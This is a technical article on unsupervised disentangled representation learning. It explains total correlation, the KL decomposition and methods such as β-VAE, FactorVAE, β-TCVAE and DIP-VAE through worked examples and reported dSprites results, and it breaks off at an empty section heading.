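# Statistical independence of latent factors as a test of disentanglement, and the limits of unsupervised learning

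## Latent factors, independence and the meaning of disentanglement

A generative model describes how data could have arisen. Many such models first choose values for a few hidden numbers, called latent variables, and then use them to generate an example, such as an image. Machine learning researchers have long wanted an algorithm that takes unlabelled data and returns a disentangled representation, in which each latent variable matches one of the real properties that differ between examples. For most data nobody has a list of the true properties, so researchers cannot check the match directly. Instead, they have usually tested whether the latent variables are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the values of the others.

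In a simple set of images, each image shows one disc on a black background, and only the disc's horizontal position, size and hue differ between images. These are the set's factors of variation, the underlying properties that change across the data. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, but three numbers are enough to reproduce any image in the set.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual assumption as a two-step process that draws a vector z from a distribution p(z), then draws the observation x from a conditional distribution p(x | z). For the disc, that means picking a position, a size and a hue, and then rendering the picture. A learning algorithm gets only the pictures and has to build its own latent vector. Each coordinate of that vector is a latent dimension, which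 may or may not match a factor of variation. Many papers write z for both vectors. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, write f for the true factors and z for the learned vector, which is clearer.

### The variational autoencoder

Most unsupervised (label-free) work on disentanglement uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE has two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and returns a distribution over latent vectors, q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. The decoder takes a latent vector and returns a distribution over images, p(x | z). The model also has a prior over latent vectors, p(z). The standard choice is a Gaussian with independent dimensions, each with mean zero and variance one.

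Training should make the observed images probable under the model. Computing the probability of even one image exactly would mean integrating over every possible z, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network, so Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big(\log p(x\mid z)\big) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

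The expectation on the left is the reconstruction term. To estimate it, we encode the image, sample a z, decode it, and score how probable the original image is under the result. The other part is the KL term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here it penalizes the encoder for the detail it passes on. For Gaussians the penalty per dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A dimension that does not depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is zero. One that encodes the disc's position precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image, has a penalty of about 3.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training therefore leaves a dimension unused unless the information it carries improves the reconstruction term by more than the penalty.

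The distribution q(z | x) belongs to a single image. Averaging it over all N images in the data set gives the aggregated posterior:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(z\mid x^{(i)})$$

Every claim about independent latent dimensions concerns q(z). This is easy to confuse with independence in q(z | x), which holds by construction in the standard VAE. Suppose the encoder stores the disc's position in both dimension 1 and dimension 2. For any one image, the noise in the two dimensions is independent, so they are independent in q(z | x). Over the whole dataset, the two dimensions rise and fall together, so they are strongly dependent in q(z).

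### What counts as disentangled

Later papers repeat the reasons that Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave in *Representation Learning* for separating factors. A photograph mixes the effects of light, shape and material in its pixels. A later task usually needs only a few of the underlying factors, but whoever trains the representation rarely knows which ones. It is therefore safer to keep nearly all the information and separate the factors than to discard information early. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a new supervised task becomes much easier if the relevant factors can be picked out directly. A classifier for "large disc" would need one number and a handful of labelled examples, whereas a classifier working from pixels would first have to learn to ignore position and hue. However, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models and could not show that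 disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

The field has no agreed definition of disentanglement. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, describe two. Under the older one, which they credit to Bengio, changing one latent dimension changes only one factor. Under the other, changing one factor changes only one latent dimension. A model can satisfy either definition without the other. For example, if a model of images of a disc spreads position over two dimensions, changing either dimension only moves the disc, but moving the disc changes both dimensions. If the model instead encodes position and size in one dimension, changing either factor changes only that dimension, but changing the dimension changes both factors. The second definition, which Locatello and colleagues adopt, is the simplest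 to work with, provided it also requires that no two factors share a dimension.

Other researchers split disentanglement into parts. According to Almudévar and Ortega, two teams independently proposed the same three properties in 2018 under different names. Modularity means that each latent dimension captures at most one factor, compactness means that each factor occupies one dimension, and explicitness means that the representation keeps all the relevant information. Theorists tend to be stricter. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) reserves the term "complete disentanglement" for a learned model whose coordinates match the true ones one to one, in any order.

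Researchers disagree about whether each factor should get exactly one dimension. Bengio and colleagues expected some factors, such as an object's position in three-dimensional space, to need several. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) allows for this by defining a representation as disentangled if it divides into subspaces such that each kind of change to the scene affects only one subspace. A subspace may have several dimensions and any choice of axes. In the paper's example, an object on a grid can move vertically, move horizontally or shift hue around a colour circle, and each kind of change leaves the other two properties as they were. An object that leaves the grid at one edge returns at the opposite edge. Under this definition, turns about the three axes of three-dimensional space cannot be given separate subspaces, because the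 order of the turns changes the result.

More recent proposals drop the distribution of the factors from the definition altogether. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) characterises factors by how they act on the observed variables, so the definition does not depend on how often factor values occur together. *L-VAE* (2025), however, still assumes that factors are independent. It takes observations to come from independent Gaussian sources and defines disentanglement as giving each source its own part of the representation.

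### Measuring dependence

Two variables a and b are independent when p(a, b) = p(a)p(b) for every pair of values. Mutual information measures the departure from that:

$$I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, in bits, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Total correlation extends the idea to any number of variables:

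$$TC(z_1,\dots,z_d) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j=1}^{d} q(z_j)\Big) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} H(z_j) - H(z_1,\dots,z_d)$$

The divergence compares the joint distribution with the one the variables would have if they kept their individual distributions but were independent. For variables with finitely many values, H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, and the right-hand side is the sum of the variables' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. For two variables, the divergence equals their mutual information.

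A set of eight disc images is small enough to work through by hand. Let position be left or right and size be small or large, with these counts:

| | small | large |
|---|---|---|
| left | 3 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 3 |

Half the discs are on the left and half are small, so independence would put two images in every cell, giving each a probability of 1/4. The cells with three images each have probability 3/8, which is 1.5 times that, and the cells with one image each have probability 1/8, which is 0.5 times that. The mutual information is 6/8 × log₂ 1.5 + 2/8 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.439 − 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. We get the same result from the entropies, which are one bit for position, one for size and 1.81 for the pair, since 1 + 1 − 1.81 = 0.19. If all the left discs were small and all the right discs were large, the mutual information would be one bit.

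Pairwise independence does not guarantee joint independence when there are three or more variables. Suppose a dataset contains two images of a disc for each combination of position (left or right) and size (small or large). The disc is red when it is small on the left or large on the right, and blue otherwise. Every pair of these variables is independent, but any two determine the third. The separate entropies add up to three bits and the joint entropy is two, so the total correlation is one bit, although every pairwise mutual information is zero.

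Latent dimensions in a VAE take continuous values, so their joint distribution can't be listed in a simple table. For the general case, Austin (2018), in *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures*, defines total correlation as the supremum of the total correlation of the cell labels over all ways of cutting each variable's range into finitely many cells.

### Why independence can stand in for disentanglement

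Kim and Mnih argue that the aggregated posterior of a disentangled representation should be a product, q(z) = ∏ q(z_j), because each latent dimension corresponds to exactly one factor and the factors are assumed to vary independently. This argument combines an assumption about the world, a small theorem and a practical convenience.

The assumption is that p(f) = ∏ p(f_k), meaning that the factors are independent across the data set. This depends on how the images were produced, so no training method can make it true. In the disc images, it can be guaranteed by drawing position, size and hue independently, and *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that the true factors in synthetic data are independent by construction. The assumption has less support for natural data. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that explanatory factors "tend to change independently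 of each other", and the same review says to expect simple, typically linear dependencies between factors in good high-level representations. Almudévar and Ortega point out that yellow banana-shaped objects are common and yellow strawberry-shaped ones are very rare, so shape and colour depend on each other in fruit. A perfect code for fruit would therefore have dependent dimensions, and a test for independence would penalise it for that.

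Grant the assumption, and the rest of the case for a good code is a matter of proof. Suppose each latent dimension z_j depends on its own factor f_j and on its own noise, and on nothing else. Then

$$q(z) = \int \prod_{j} q(z_j\mid f_j)\,p(f_j)\,df = \prod_{j}\int q(z_j\mid f_j)\,p(f_j)\,df_j = \prod_j q(z_j)$$

and the dimensions inherit the independence of the factors. Spare dimensions that hold pure noise do no harm, because they are independent of everything. Austin states a general fact behind this: if each variable X_i determines a new variable Y_i, the total correlation of the new variables cannot exceed that of the old. Factors that start at zero stay at zero, however the code bends or stretches each one.

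Researchers then have a test that needs no labels, because computing q(z) requires only the images and the encoder. They don't need to know that the images vary in position or size. Estimating the total correlation accurately from samples is a separate and substantial difficulty.

The proof shows only that if the factors are independent and the code is disentangled, the latent dimensions are independent. Dependent dimensions are therefore evidence that the code is entangled or that the factors are not independent. Independence alone does not show that the code is disentangled. Kim and Mnih call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient, and give the extreme case of an encoder that returns the prior for every image. Its total correlation is zero, but z carries no information about the data.

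The reconstruction term rules that encoder out, but it does not rule out codes that keep all the information. Suppose the disc has four equally common hues. A model can number them 0 to 3 and write the number in binary across two dimensions. The two binary digits are independent and the hue is fully recoverable, yet one factor now occupies two dimensions. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this factor disintegration and reports it in a trained VAE that used several independent dimensions for the hue of a wall. This is a problem only if disentanglement is taken to require compactness.

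A worse problem is that independent latents can mix the factors. In the earlier set with two images in every cell, now with the colour fixed, let z₁ record whether the disc is on the left, and let z₂ record whether it is small on the left or large on the right, the rule that earlier set the colour. These latents are independent fair coin flips that together determine position and size exactly, yet moving the disc from left to right flips both. This code does as well on every test of independence as one that records position and size separately, and Locatello and colleagues have proved that continuous factors allow infinitely many mixed codes of the same kind.

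### From Watanabe to the VAE

Watanabe first studied total correlation in 1960, long before its use in machine learning, and according to Austin several later authors rediscovered and renamed it. Separately, soon after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined redundancy, scientists suggested that the concept might help to explain perception. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), the physiologist Horace Barlow judged that the original hypothesis had put too much emphasis on compression and on using few neurons.

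Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, supplied the most important concept here, the factorial code, in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. They had no efficient general method for finding one. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed one for neural networks. Each unit of the code has a predictor network that is trained to predict the unit's value from all the other units. The predictors are trained to reduce their squared error, while the units are trained to increase it. If the units' training succeeds, the best prediction for each unit is its average value, regardless of the values of the others. For binary units this amounts to independence, but Schmidhuber pointed out that for real-valued units it need not. In his experiments, predictors with hidden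 layers did better, and he explained why with a case like the three-way colour rule above, which a linear predictor cannot detect.

He hoped for something close to what was later called disentanglement. Given images of several objects with independent positions, he expected a factorial code to assign a different symbol to each object's position. He also required that the input be recoverable from the code, much as a VAE does through its reconstruction term. He noticed that with real-valued units, a single unit could in theory carry the whole input, and independence would then force all the others to be constant. For the disc images, such a code would pack position, size and colour into one number while losing no information and having a total correlation of zero.

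Hinton and Zemel later devised an objective for training autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, to find non-linear factorial codes. Kingma and Welling's VAE gave autoencoders a probabilistic form with a factorised prior. In 2018, Kim and Mnih added Watanabe's total correlation to the VAE objective as a penalty and estimated it with a second network trained alongside the encoder.

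## Training a model to make its latent dimensions independent

The ordinary VAE objective penalises dependence between latent dimensions because its KL term contains the total correlation. Researchers have strengthened this penalty either by raising the weight on the whole KL term or by estimating the dependence and penalising it separately. The dependence is hard to estimate, and methods that take the second approach differ mainly in how they estimate it.

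### What the KL term contains

For one image, the KL term is the average of log(q(z | x)/p(z)) over latent vectors sampled from the encoder's distribution. Training minimises the mean of this quantity over the whole data set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split that mean into three parts. They multiply and divide inside the logarithm by the aggregated posterior q(z) and by the product of its separate distributions:

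$$\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \log\frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)}$$

The inserted factors cancel, so the equation holds for any encoder. We then average each logarithm over all images and their latent vectors. The one with q(z | x)/q(z) becomes the mutual information between the image and the latent vector, and the one with q(z)/∏q(z_j) becomes the total correlation. For the remaining logarithm we need the fact that the prior is itself a product, p(z) = ∏p(z_j). The logarithm is then a sum with one entry per dimension, and each entry averages to an ordinary KL divergence for that dimension:

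$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x^{(i)})\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + TC(z) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information the latent vector carries about which image was encoded. For a dataset of N images it cannot exceed ln N, which is 13.5 nats for dSprites, a standard test set of 737,280 images of simple white shapes. The dimension-wise KL compares each dimension's overall distribution with the prior and ignores how the dimensions relate to one another. Kim and Mnih used a coarser split from earlier research, which combines the total correlation and the dimension-wise KL into D_KL(q(z)‖p(z)). *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) uses the three-part version to learn latent variables from simulated fluid flows.

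The three parts are easy to calculate in a Gaussian example. Suppose the disc's position f has mean zero and variance one across the data set. An encoder copies it into two dimensions, each equal to √0.8 · f plus its own noise of variance 0.2. Each dimension then has variance one and matches the prior, so the dimension-wise KL is zero. The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.8, so their total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. Together the dimensions carry ½ ln 9, or 1.10 nats, of information about the position. The KL term is the sum of the three parts, 1.61 nats.

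Another encoder could use a single dimension with noise of variance 1/9 and leave the other unused. Its code would hold the same 1.10 nats and the decoder could recover the position just as precisely, but the KL term would be 1.10. The plain VAE objective therefore favours the code without the duplicate, and the difference in KL is exactly the total correlation.

### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a constant β greater than one:

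$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big(\log p(x\mid z)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The reasoning was that a stronger pull towards a prior with independent dimensions would make the encoder's dimensions independent too, and would limit how much the latent vector could carry. In terms of the three-part split, β multiplies everything. The extra weight on the total correlation favours independent dimensions, while the extra weight on the mutual information penalises every detail the encoder passes on, duplicated or not. Here are the penalties for the two position codes, in nats:

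| | Position in two dimensions | Position in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Information about position | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Total correlation | 0.51 | 0 |
| Penalty in a plain VAE | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Penalty in a β-VAE with β = 4 | 6.44 | 4.39 |
| Penalty with only the total correlation weighted by 4 | 3.14 | 1.10 |

With β = 4, the penalty on the duplicated code is 2.04 nats higher than on the single copy, four times the gap in a plain VAE. But the penalty on the single copy also quadruples, although there is nothing wrong with that code. An encoder trained this way drops any detail that does not improve the reconstruction term by at least four nats for each nat of information. Applying the weight only to the total correlation keeps the gap at 2.04 nats and leaves the penalty on the information at 1.10 nats.

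This is why β-VAE's reconstructions get worse as its latent dimensions become more independent. Kim and Mnih conclude that some value of β above one gives the best disentanglement, and that beyond it the latent vector holds too little information to recover the factors. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) point out in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* that at very large β the means go to zero and the variances to one for every image. On dSprites with β = 60, they found that every image their β-VAE generated looked like a hazy blob.

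*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) also attributes the poor reconstructions to the limited capacity of the latent vector. One response was to let the capacity grow during training. AnnealedVAE, as Locatello and colleagues describe it, replaces the weighted KL term with γ|D_KL − C| and gradually raises the target C from zero. While C is small, the network should encode whichever factor most reduces the reconstruction error, then add the others one at a time. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines a KL weight, a target capacity and a separate weight on the total correlation in one objective. Setting the total correlation weight and the capacity to zero gives β-VAE.

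### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the plain VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The KL term already contains the total correlation once, so the total correlation has an overall weight of 1 + γ. The last row of the table corresponds to γ = 3.

Calculating the total correlation exactly at every training step is impractical. The aggregated posterior q(z) is a mixture of N Gaussians, one for each image, so evaluating it once takes a pass through the whole data set. Sampling from q(z) only requires encoding a random image and drawing a latent vector. To sample from the product ∏q(z_j), Kim and Mnih encode a batch of images, write the latent vectors as the rows of a table, and shuffle each column separately. Each dimension keeps the same set of values, but the values in a row now come from different images, which removes any dependence between dimensions.

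They then train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell real latent vectors from shuffled ones. Let D(z) be its estimate of the probability that z is real. If the training data contain equal numbers of real and shuffled vectors, the best possible discriminator outputs q(z) divided by q(z) + ∏q(z_j). Its odds, D/(1 − D), then equal the ratio q(z)/∏q(z_j), and the average logarithm of that ratio over real vectors is the total correlation:

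$$TC(z) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left(\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}\right)$$

Take the eight discs from the earlier table as an example, with position and size as the two latent dimensions. Small discs on the left have probability 3/8 in the real data and 1/4 after shuffling, so the best discriminator gives them a 0.6 probability of being real, which is odds of 1.5. Large discs on the left have probability 1/8 in the real data and 1/4 after shuffling, so the discriminator outputs 1/3, which is odds of 0.5. On the right, large discs have odds of 1.5 and small discs have odds of 0.5. Averaging the base-2 logarithms of the odds over the real discs gives 0.19 bits, the same value as the direct calculation.

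Each training step starts with a batch of 64 images. With the discriminator fixed, the step adjusts the encoder and decoder to improve reconstruction and to reduce both the KL term and the average log odds. It then encodes another batch, shuffles the resulting vectors, and trains the discriminator to separate the shuffled vectors from the real ones. Kim and Mnih's discriminator has six layers of 1,000 units each.

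Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. This training is often unstable, partly because the distributions of real and generated images may not overlap at all. Kim and Mnih found their own training stable. Their latent vectors had only about ten dimensions, and the distributions of real and shuffled vectors did overlap.

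The discriminator estimates total correlation poorly, and its estimate was consistently lower than the true value in the dSprites runs. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the gradients were good enough to make the latent dimensions more independent.

### β-TCVAE

Chen and colleagues avoid training a second network by estimating q(z) from the images in the current batch. Their β-TCVAE applies a weight β to the total correlation and leaves the mutual information and the dimension-wise KL at weight one, which makes its objective equivalent to FactorVAE's with β = 1 + γ.

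An obvious way to estimate the total correlation is to average the encoder's distributions over a random batch. Kim and Mnih tried this, but even with batches of 10,000 images their estimates came out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The encoder's Gaussians become narrow during training, so a latent vector from one image lies far out in the tails of nearly all the others. A random batch of 64 from dSprites contains the image that produced a given vector only about once in 11,500 draws. Without that image, the estimate of q(z) is close to zero. The estimates of the separate q(z_j) are much less affected, because Gaussians overlap far more in one dimension than in ten.

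Chen and colleagues' remedy is to make sure that the image behind each latent vector is always in the batch. For a batch of M images out of N, with z⁽ⁱ⁾ sampled from the encoder's distribution for image i, their estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big(\log q(z)\big) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\left(\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q\big(z^{(i)}\mid x^{(j)}\big)\right)$$

The 1/M is the usual average over a batch. The additional 1/N corrects for always including image i in the batch, since a random draw would pick it with probability 1/N. This method is called minibatch-weighted sampling.

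The estimate is biased downwards for two reasons. First, the correction covers only batches that contain image i, so it omits what batches without that image contribute to q(z). The size of this error depends on how much the encoder's distributions overlap. The estimate of q(z) is too low by a factor of about M if image i supplies nearly all the density at z⁽ⁱ⁾, and by a factor of N if the encoder returns the same distribution for every image. Second, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so even an unbiased estimate of q(z) would give a value of log q(z) that is too low on average.

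The factor 1/N is constant, so it doesn't affect the gradients. The rest of the formula is the aggregated posterior of the batch, so the encoder in effect trains as if the batch were the whole data set. Chen and colleagues used large batches to limit the bias, but found that smaller ones still worked. They also derived a variant that gives image i its proper weight of 1/N and spreads the remaining weight over the other images. This variant gives an unbiased estimate of q(z), but not of log q(z), and it performed about the same. Kim and Mnih had also tried sampling latent vectors from the batch and saw a trade-off much like β-VAE's, but they acknowledged that Chen and colleagues got better results with this approach.

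Chen and colleagues also tested whether the other two parts of the split matter. In one experiment they removed the penalty on mutual information, and in another they replaced the Gaussian prior with a flexible learned one, which largely removes the effect of the dimension-wise KL. Neither change made a significant difference. They concluded that the weight on the total correlation is the one worth tuning.

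### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues avoid estimating any density. Their DIP-VAE (for "disentangled inferred prior") adds a penalty that pushes a covariance matrix of the latent dimensions towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Covariances are easy to compute from a batch. The covariance of z over the whole data set is the sum of two matrices:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big(\Sigma(x)\big) + \mathrm{Cov}_{p(x)}\big(\mu(x)\big)$$

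Here μ(x) is the encoder's mean for image x and Σ(x) is its noise covariance. The noise in different dimensions is independent, so Σ(x) is diagonal, and any correlation between dimensions comes from the means.

DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the means, Cov(μ(x)), towards the identity, and DIP-VAE-II does the same with the covariance matrix of z. In the earlier example with position copied into two dimensions, the two means each have variance 0.8, and their covariance is 0.8. The two dimensions of z have the same covariance, but each has variance 1. Both methods therefore penalise the covariance, but only DIP-VAE-I also penalises the variances, because those of the means are below 1.

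DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II differ in how they treat a dimension that the model does not need. Such a dimension has a mean of zero for every image and noise with variance one. DIP-VAE-II does not penalise it, because the combined variance of its mean and noise is already one. DIP-VAE-I penalises it because its mean does not vary, which pushes the model to encode something in it. If the data have fewer factors than the model has dimensions, one factor may then be split across several dimensions. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend DIP-VAE-II for such data and expect DIP-VAE-I to suit images with many factors, such as photographs of faces.

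Zero covariance does not imply independence. Let z₁ be a standard Gaussian and z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2. Both have mean zero and variance one, and their covariance is zero, so the DIP penalty is zero even though z₁ determines z₂. Kumar and colleagues suggest also penalising third-order moments, which are zero for the Gaussian prior, and they did so for DIP-VAE-II on dSprites. For this pair, the average of z₁²z₂ is √2, so a third-order penalty that covers such products would penalise the dependence.

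### The Gaussian channel autoencoder

*Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (Yeats, Liu and Li, 2023) replaces the VAE with a Gaussian channel autoencoder, which has no prior and no KL term. The encoder returns a single vector with every coordinate between −3 and 3, the model adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the result. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on dependence between the latent dimensions. Together, the bounded range and the noise limit how much information each dimension can carry.

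Yeats and colleagues suspected that methods based on total correlation are unreliable because they need a model of the joint density q(z), which is hard to learn in many dimensions. To test this, they trained a discriminator to tell Gaussian samples from uniform noise and recovered the Gaussian density from the discriminator's odds. This worked up to about eight dimensions, but failed beyond that because hardly any uniform samples landed near the data. Estimating the distribution of one variable given all the others still worked in high dimensions, although it took longer. These results are only indirect evidence about FactorVAE, because its discriminator compares real vectors with shuffled ones, which overlap much more than Gaussian data and uniform noise do.

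Their method therefore uses one small discriminator per latent dimension, which estimates the distribution of that dimension given the rest. The arrangement resembles Schmidhuber's predictors from 1992, but the discriminators estimate a whole distribution where his predictors estimated a single value. The measure of dependence behind it is the dual total correlation:

$$DTC(z) = H(z_1,\dots,z_d) - \sum_{i} H(z_i\mid z_{\setminus i})$$

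Here z with subscript \i means all the dimensions except the i-th. Like total correlation, it is zero exactly when all the variables are independent, and the two add up to a simple quantity:

$$TC(z) + DTC(z) = \sum_i I(z_i;\, z_{\setminus i})$$

In the earlier example where position and size determine the colour, the total correlation is one bit. The joint entropy is two bits and any two variables determine the third, so the dual total correlation is two bits. The total correlation and dual total correlation add up to three bits, one for each variable.

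Before minimising this sum, Yeats and colleagues multiply each dimension's share by a quantity that grows with that dimension's variance. When they left out this weighting, the latent dimensions still became independent, but their variances fluctuated during training and the model matched the true factors less well.

### The reported results

We cannot use total correlation alone to choose the best of these models, because it is also zero for Kim and Mnih's encoder that ignores its input. The other two parts of the KL term are zero for that encoder too, so only the reconstruction term penalizes it. Kim and Mnih therefore compared the disentanglement scores of different models at the same reconstruction error.

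Kim and Mnih also had to replace the score used by Higgins and colleagues, who had held one factor fixed, varied the others at random, and trained a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from the differences between latent vectors. In a test that left out shape, Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that ignored orientation entirely but still scored 100%, because the classifier could recognise orientation as the case in which no other factor was fixed. For their own score, they encode a set of images that share one factor's value and find the latent dimension that varies least relative to its usual spread. Each set adds one vote linking that dimension to the shared factor. They then assign each dimension the factor with the most votes, and the score is the accuracy of these assignments.

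Kim and Mnih trained every setting with 10 random seeds on dSprites, which has five factors (shape, scale, orientation and the two coordinates of position). The best average score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE, with γ = 40, and about 0.73 for β-VAE, with β = 4. Both had a reconstruction error of around 45. The best single FactorVAE model scored 0.889, and the best single β-VAE model scored 0.814. Neither method captured shape reliably, which Kim and Mnih attributed partly to using continuous latent variables for a factor with three discrete values.

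On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with six factors, the two methods had similar best average scores. FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error, 3,515 compared with 3,570. The best model from each method scored 1.00, but many models trained with other seeds failed to separate shape from scale.

Two variants of FactorVAE pulled q(z) towards the Gaussian prior instead of the product of its marginal distributions, and both scored somewhat lower than the original on dSprites.

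Chen and colleagues trained models on dSprites and synthetic 3D faces and scored them by the mutual information gap. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a single dimension holds most of the information about each factor. β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods they compared. On dSprites, the best β-TCVAE scored 0.53 and the best β-VAE 0.50, so β-TCVAE mainly improved the chance of a good run, and about half of its runs could still do poorly. When averaged over 40 initialisations for each value of β, lower total correlation went with higher scores, more strongly for β-TCVAE than for β-VAE. These averages do not show that total correlation can be used to pick the best of several models trained in the same way.

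Kumar and colleagues scored dSprites models by how much better the best single dimension predicts each factor than the next best does. They call this the SAP score, and a higher score is better:

| Model | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weaker penalty | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
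| DIP-VAE-II, stronger penalty | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-II nearly matched the strongest β-VAE with about 30% less reconstruction error, though its reconstructions were still much worse than a plain VAE's. The advantage was clearer on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, where DIP-VAE-I and a β-VAE with β = 32 had almost the same SAP score but reconstruction errors of 0.090 and 0.157, respectively.

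Yeats and colleagues tested their autoencoder on dSprites and on 360 simulated signals from a particle accelerator, which have only two factors. Adding the penalty raised the mutual information gap on dSprites from about 0.03 to 0.35. The autoencoder's scores also varied little between runs, but FactorVAE still did better on Kim and Mnih's score. When they doubled the number of latent dimensions from 10 to 20, their model kept its scores while FactorVAE's fell on every measure, though a stronger penalty restored most of them. Training one discriminator per dimension takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to the learning rate.

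The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the set-up. Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites when its networks had only fully connected layers, and Locatello and colleagues found in a large comparison that no method was best on every data set. Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, moved FactorVAE's shuffling and discriminator into a GAN and compared the resulting model with the earlier methods on dSprites, over 10 runs each. A classifier predicted the true factors from FactorVAE's latent vectors no better than from a plain VAE's, with scores of 0.41 and 0.42. Wang and Yao set the weight on the total correlation to 6.4, whereas Kim and Mnih's best dSprites models used 35 to 40.

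## Measuring dependence by cutting value ranges into cells

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE can train on estimates of total correlation whose gradients are only roughly right, but to check a finished model, researchers need a number they can interpret. The simplest method takes two latent dimensions at a time, cuts the range of each into cells, and compares the number of points in each pair of cells with the number expected under independence. It needs no second network and assumes nothing about the form of the dependence. But the measured dependence changes with the number and position of the cuts, and on average it is above zero even when the dimensions are independent.

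### Counting points in cells

We encode N images and draw one latent vector for each, which gives N samples from the aggregated posterior. We then cut the ranges of z₁ and z₂ into B cells each. Let n_ij be the number of points with z₁ in cell i and z₂ in cell j. Under independence, the expected count e_ij is the total for row i times the total for column j, divided by N. The binned estimate of the mutual information is

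$$\hat I(z_1;z_2)=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_{ij}}{e_{ij}}$$

and empty cells add nothing. This is the calculation for the eight discs, in nats instead of bits. According to Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, the widely used code library disentanglement_lib applies the same formula to pairs of one factor and one latent dimension. A common setting is 20 cells per dimension and 10,000 points, which makes a grid of 400 cells with 25 points in each on average.

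The points should be sampled latent vectors, because the encoder's means can give a different answer. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) computed correlation matrices from both samples and means. For FactorVAE and β-VAE, the matrices computed from means misrepresented how independent the dimensions were. One likely reason is that the means of an unused dimension hardly vary. Computing a correlation divides by that tiny variation, so a trace of shared signal can look like a strong link.

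Do and Tran also point out that two dimensions of pure noise have the lowest mutual information. Their alternative score is low only for a pair that is both independent and informative. It adds the entropies of the two dimensions and subtracts the joint entropy of their means. The means of noise dimensions are constant and have no entropy, so nothing is subtracted and the score is high. In a FactorVAE trained on celebrity faces, the two most informative dimensions scored 0.008 and the two least informative scored 4.858.

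### Why independent dimensions score above zero

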